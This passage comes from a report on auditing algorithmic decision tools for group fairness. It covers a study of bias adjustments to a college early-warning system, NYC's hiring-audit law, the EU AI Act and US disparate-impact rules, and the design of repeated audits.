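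None of the six adjustments gave consistent improvements. One tried to make the system equally good at recognising successful women and successful men. It cut that gap from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but only by flagging far fewer students of either sex. The system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. A manager whose dashboard showed only the smaller gap would think the adjustment had worked. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the metrics on the dashboard converge while the errors that affect students persist or get worse.

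Two other adjustments treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, so both adjustments predicted success for more of them, even though the system already predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. The system had missed 56% of struggling international students, and one of the adjustments raised that to 77%.

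Before any adjustment, the system missed 56% of struggling international students, compared with 44% of struggling domestic students. The paper describes international students as already advantaged because the system rated them highly, but a high rating is a disadvantage for a struggling student who needs a call from an adviser. An agency has to decide whether being flagged helps or burdens people before it can tell which group needs a correction.

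A fourth adjustment set separate cutoffs so that the system flagged about half of every group. The system then missed only about 12% of struggling women and men, a great improvement, but the college had too few advisers to contact everyone flagged. Each of its 15 advisers would have had to contact about 100 of the 3,000 new students in the first weeks of term. The remaining two adjustments changed little for most students.

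These results don't contradict the findings on group-specific cutoffs. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the number of places fixed and equalised the share of people in need whom a programme reached in each group. None of the six adjustments did exactly that, but a college with scores, group labels and past outcomes could try it without access to the vendor's model.

The exact figures may not apply to a real vendor's system, because McConvey and colleagues couldn't compare the replica's predictions with the original's. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods, including the rule that treated a small group as a disadvantaged one. But a college would face the same choices and might make the same mistake. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that give the buyer details of the training data, regular audits, the right to have the model retrained and a remedy if disparities exceed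 an agreed limit. They warn that audit rights often achieve little when a vendor won't cooperate, so an agency should ask for the data before it signs.

### What the law asks auditors to examine

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-known law that requires bias audits, but it concerns hiring and promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law covers city agencies as well as private employers. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and notified candidates.

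The audit must compare groups by sex, race and the combination of the two. It reports each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group scoring above the median if the tool scores them. It then divides each rate by the highest group rate. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the law sets no pass mark. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

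The median may have little to do with the cutoff an employer uses. In the earlier example of 20 people with equal average scores, 30% of group A and 50% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.6. At a cutoff of 8, the ratio is 0.25. The law also doesn't require figures on who was hired, so an employer can comply without anyone finding out whether the groups were hired at different rates.

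Few employers have published an audit report or a notice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of the websites of 391 employers, 267 of which had open jobs in the city. Among those 267, researchers found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%). Gerchick and colleagues give slightly different totals for the same study, 13 distinct reports and 13 notices. Employers that published no report did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such a tool and employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs is covered.

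Enforcement has been weak too. The state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

The European Union's AI Act covers public services more directly. It classifies as high-risk the systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must check their data for bias and correct it. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the system may harm and how people will oversee it, but they could complete that assessment without calculating a service rate.

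These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The regulation gives developers and users of older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly after the duties begin.

The same amendment helps auditors who lack group data. It allows agencies that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could seriously harm people. It doesn't oblige them to look for bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymous data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An agency that wants to compare one year with the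 next should therefore plan to keep anonymous totals for each group at each step.

US law on disparate impact in public programmes has been narrowing. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce the disparate-impact rules. An executive order in April 2025 made that enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

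Other agencies have separate regulations, so an auditor should check the current rules of whichever agency funds the programme. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and no agency can undo that ruling by changing its regulations. State law may require more. An audit of service rates is useful even where no law requires one, because an agency has to measure a gap before it can correct it.

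### Repeating the audit

A single audit can mislead if the gap is changing, as it was in Barcelona, so agencies should recalculate the same rates, with the same denominators, at regular intervals. This can easily fail, as it did in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of 25 hiring audit reports from 2023. Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address, and without a version number readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. An agency should keep every report and record the tool's version, the cutoff and the period covered.

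Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the true gap never changes and an agency investigates whenever a quarterly figure is more than two standard errors from its usual level. Over three years, the agency has about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance falls to about 3%.

The wider limit makes real changes harder to spot. If 500 people in each group apply every quarter and about 20% get the service, three standard errors is 7.6 percentage points for a quarter and 3.8 for a full year. The agency could use quarterly figures to catch sudden failures, such as a broken data feed, and yearly figures to catch slow changes.

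Some events should lead to a new audit even if the gap looks stable:

- a new version of the tool, a retrained model or a different predicted outcome
- a change in the cutoff, the eligibility rules or the documents people need
- the loss or addition of a data source
- a marked rise in fallback assessments, overrides or records with no group information
- a large change in the number of places or in the way people apply
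- complaints or successful appeals that cluster in one group or office

The European rule for older systems depends on significant changes in design, so it would miss several other changes that affect fairness. For example, a county could leave its software unchanged but cut its housing programme from 500 places to 100. This could move the effective cutoff to a part of the scale where the groups' scores differ much more.

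Agencies also have to know which tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that California's state government declared six high-risk systems in 2026, a year after declaring none. At least some of the six were already in use when officials reported none, so an auditor working from the official list would not have known to audit them.
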